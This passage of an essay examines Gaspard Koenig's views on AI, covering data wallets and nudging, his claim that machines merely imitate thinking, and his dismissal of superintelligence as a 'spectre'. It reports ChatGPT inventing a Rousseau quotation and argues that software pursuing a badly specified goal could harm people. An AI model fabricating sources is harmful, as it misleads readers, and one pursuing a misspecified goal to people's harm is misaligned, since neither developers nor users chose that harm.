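Enjalbert notes, however, that this freedom requires people to own their data, have the technical means to move it, and have the time, money and skills to keep making choices. Few people have all of these. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes a related dilemma. People who face complex decisions may become overwhelmed and lose their agency, but if they turn to AI for help, whoever frames the options may compromise their autonomy.

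The data wallet is meant to escape this dilemma by letting people set their terms in advance. But someone who sets terms in January cannot foresee an app that appears in June. Bellanger also observed that people faced with the new GDPR notices simply clicked OK. Many would probably accept whatever terms an intermediary suggested, so those defaults would be a nudge too.

### Imitation and superintelligence

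Koenig said in 2023 that a machine does not think but "imitates thinking by correlating results of human labour". He also called malevolent superintelligence a "spectre". Napreenko, introducing the interview, used the word "myths", which is dismissive in much the same way.

His experience with ChatGPT had reinforced this view. He asked it for philosophers' remarks on compost and received a fine quotation from Rousseau's *Emile*, but could not find it in the book. He concluded that nobody can verify or refute the knowledge ChatGPT offers, although he had refuted some of it himself by checking Rousseau's text.

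Yet he granted in the same interview that a machine given enough labelled pictures eventually recognises a cat better than a human does, and that machines have long beaten people at chess. His statement may still hold if "imitates" describes only what happens inside the machine, but then it gives no reason to expect a limit on what machines can achieve. He added that chess is more popular than ever, because what machines can do matters little. That may be true of a game people play for pleasure, but it is no reason to worry less about a machine that could do harm.

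Koenig also dismissed only the most extreme form of the danger. Software could harm people without being malevolent or all-powerful, for example by pursuing a goal its developers specified badly. His view that human beings simply use technology leaves little room for this, since neither the developers nor the users would have chosen the harm. This possibility does not prove that superintelligence is coming, but calling superintelligence a "spectre" is not a reason to ignore it.

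Koenig's rejection of a moratorium and his ranking of lost judgement above catastrophe both depend on these statements about machines, but his case for data ownership, competition and personal discipline does not, and neither does his warning about films and routes. Koralus's argument that nudging on the scale AI makes possible threatens autonomy does not depend on superintelligence either. More capable machines may even strengthen this part of Koenig's case, because people have less reason to deliberate when the software advising them is usually right.
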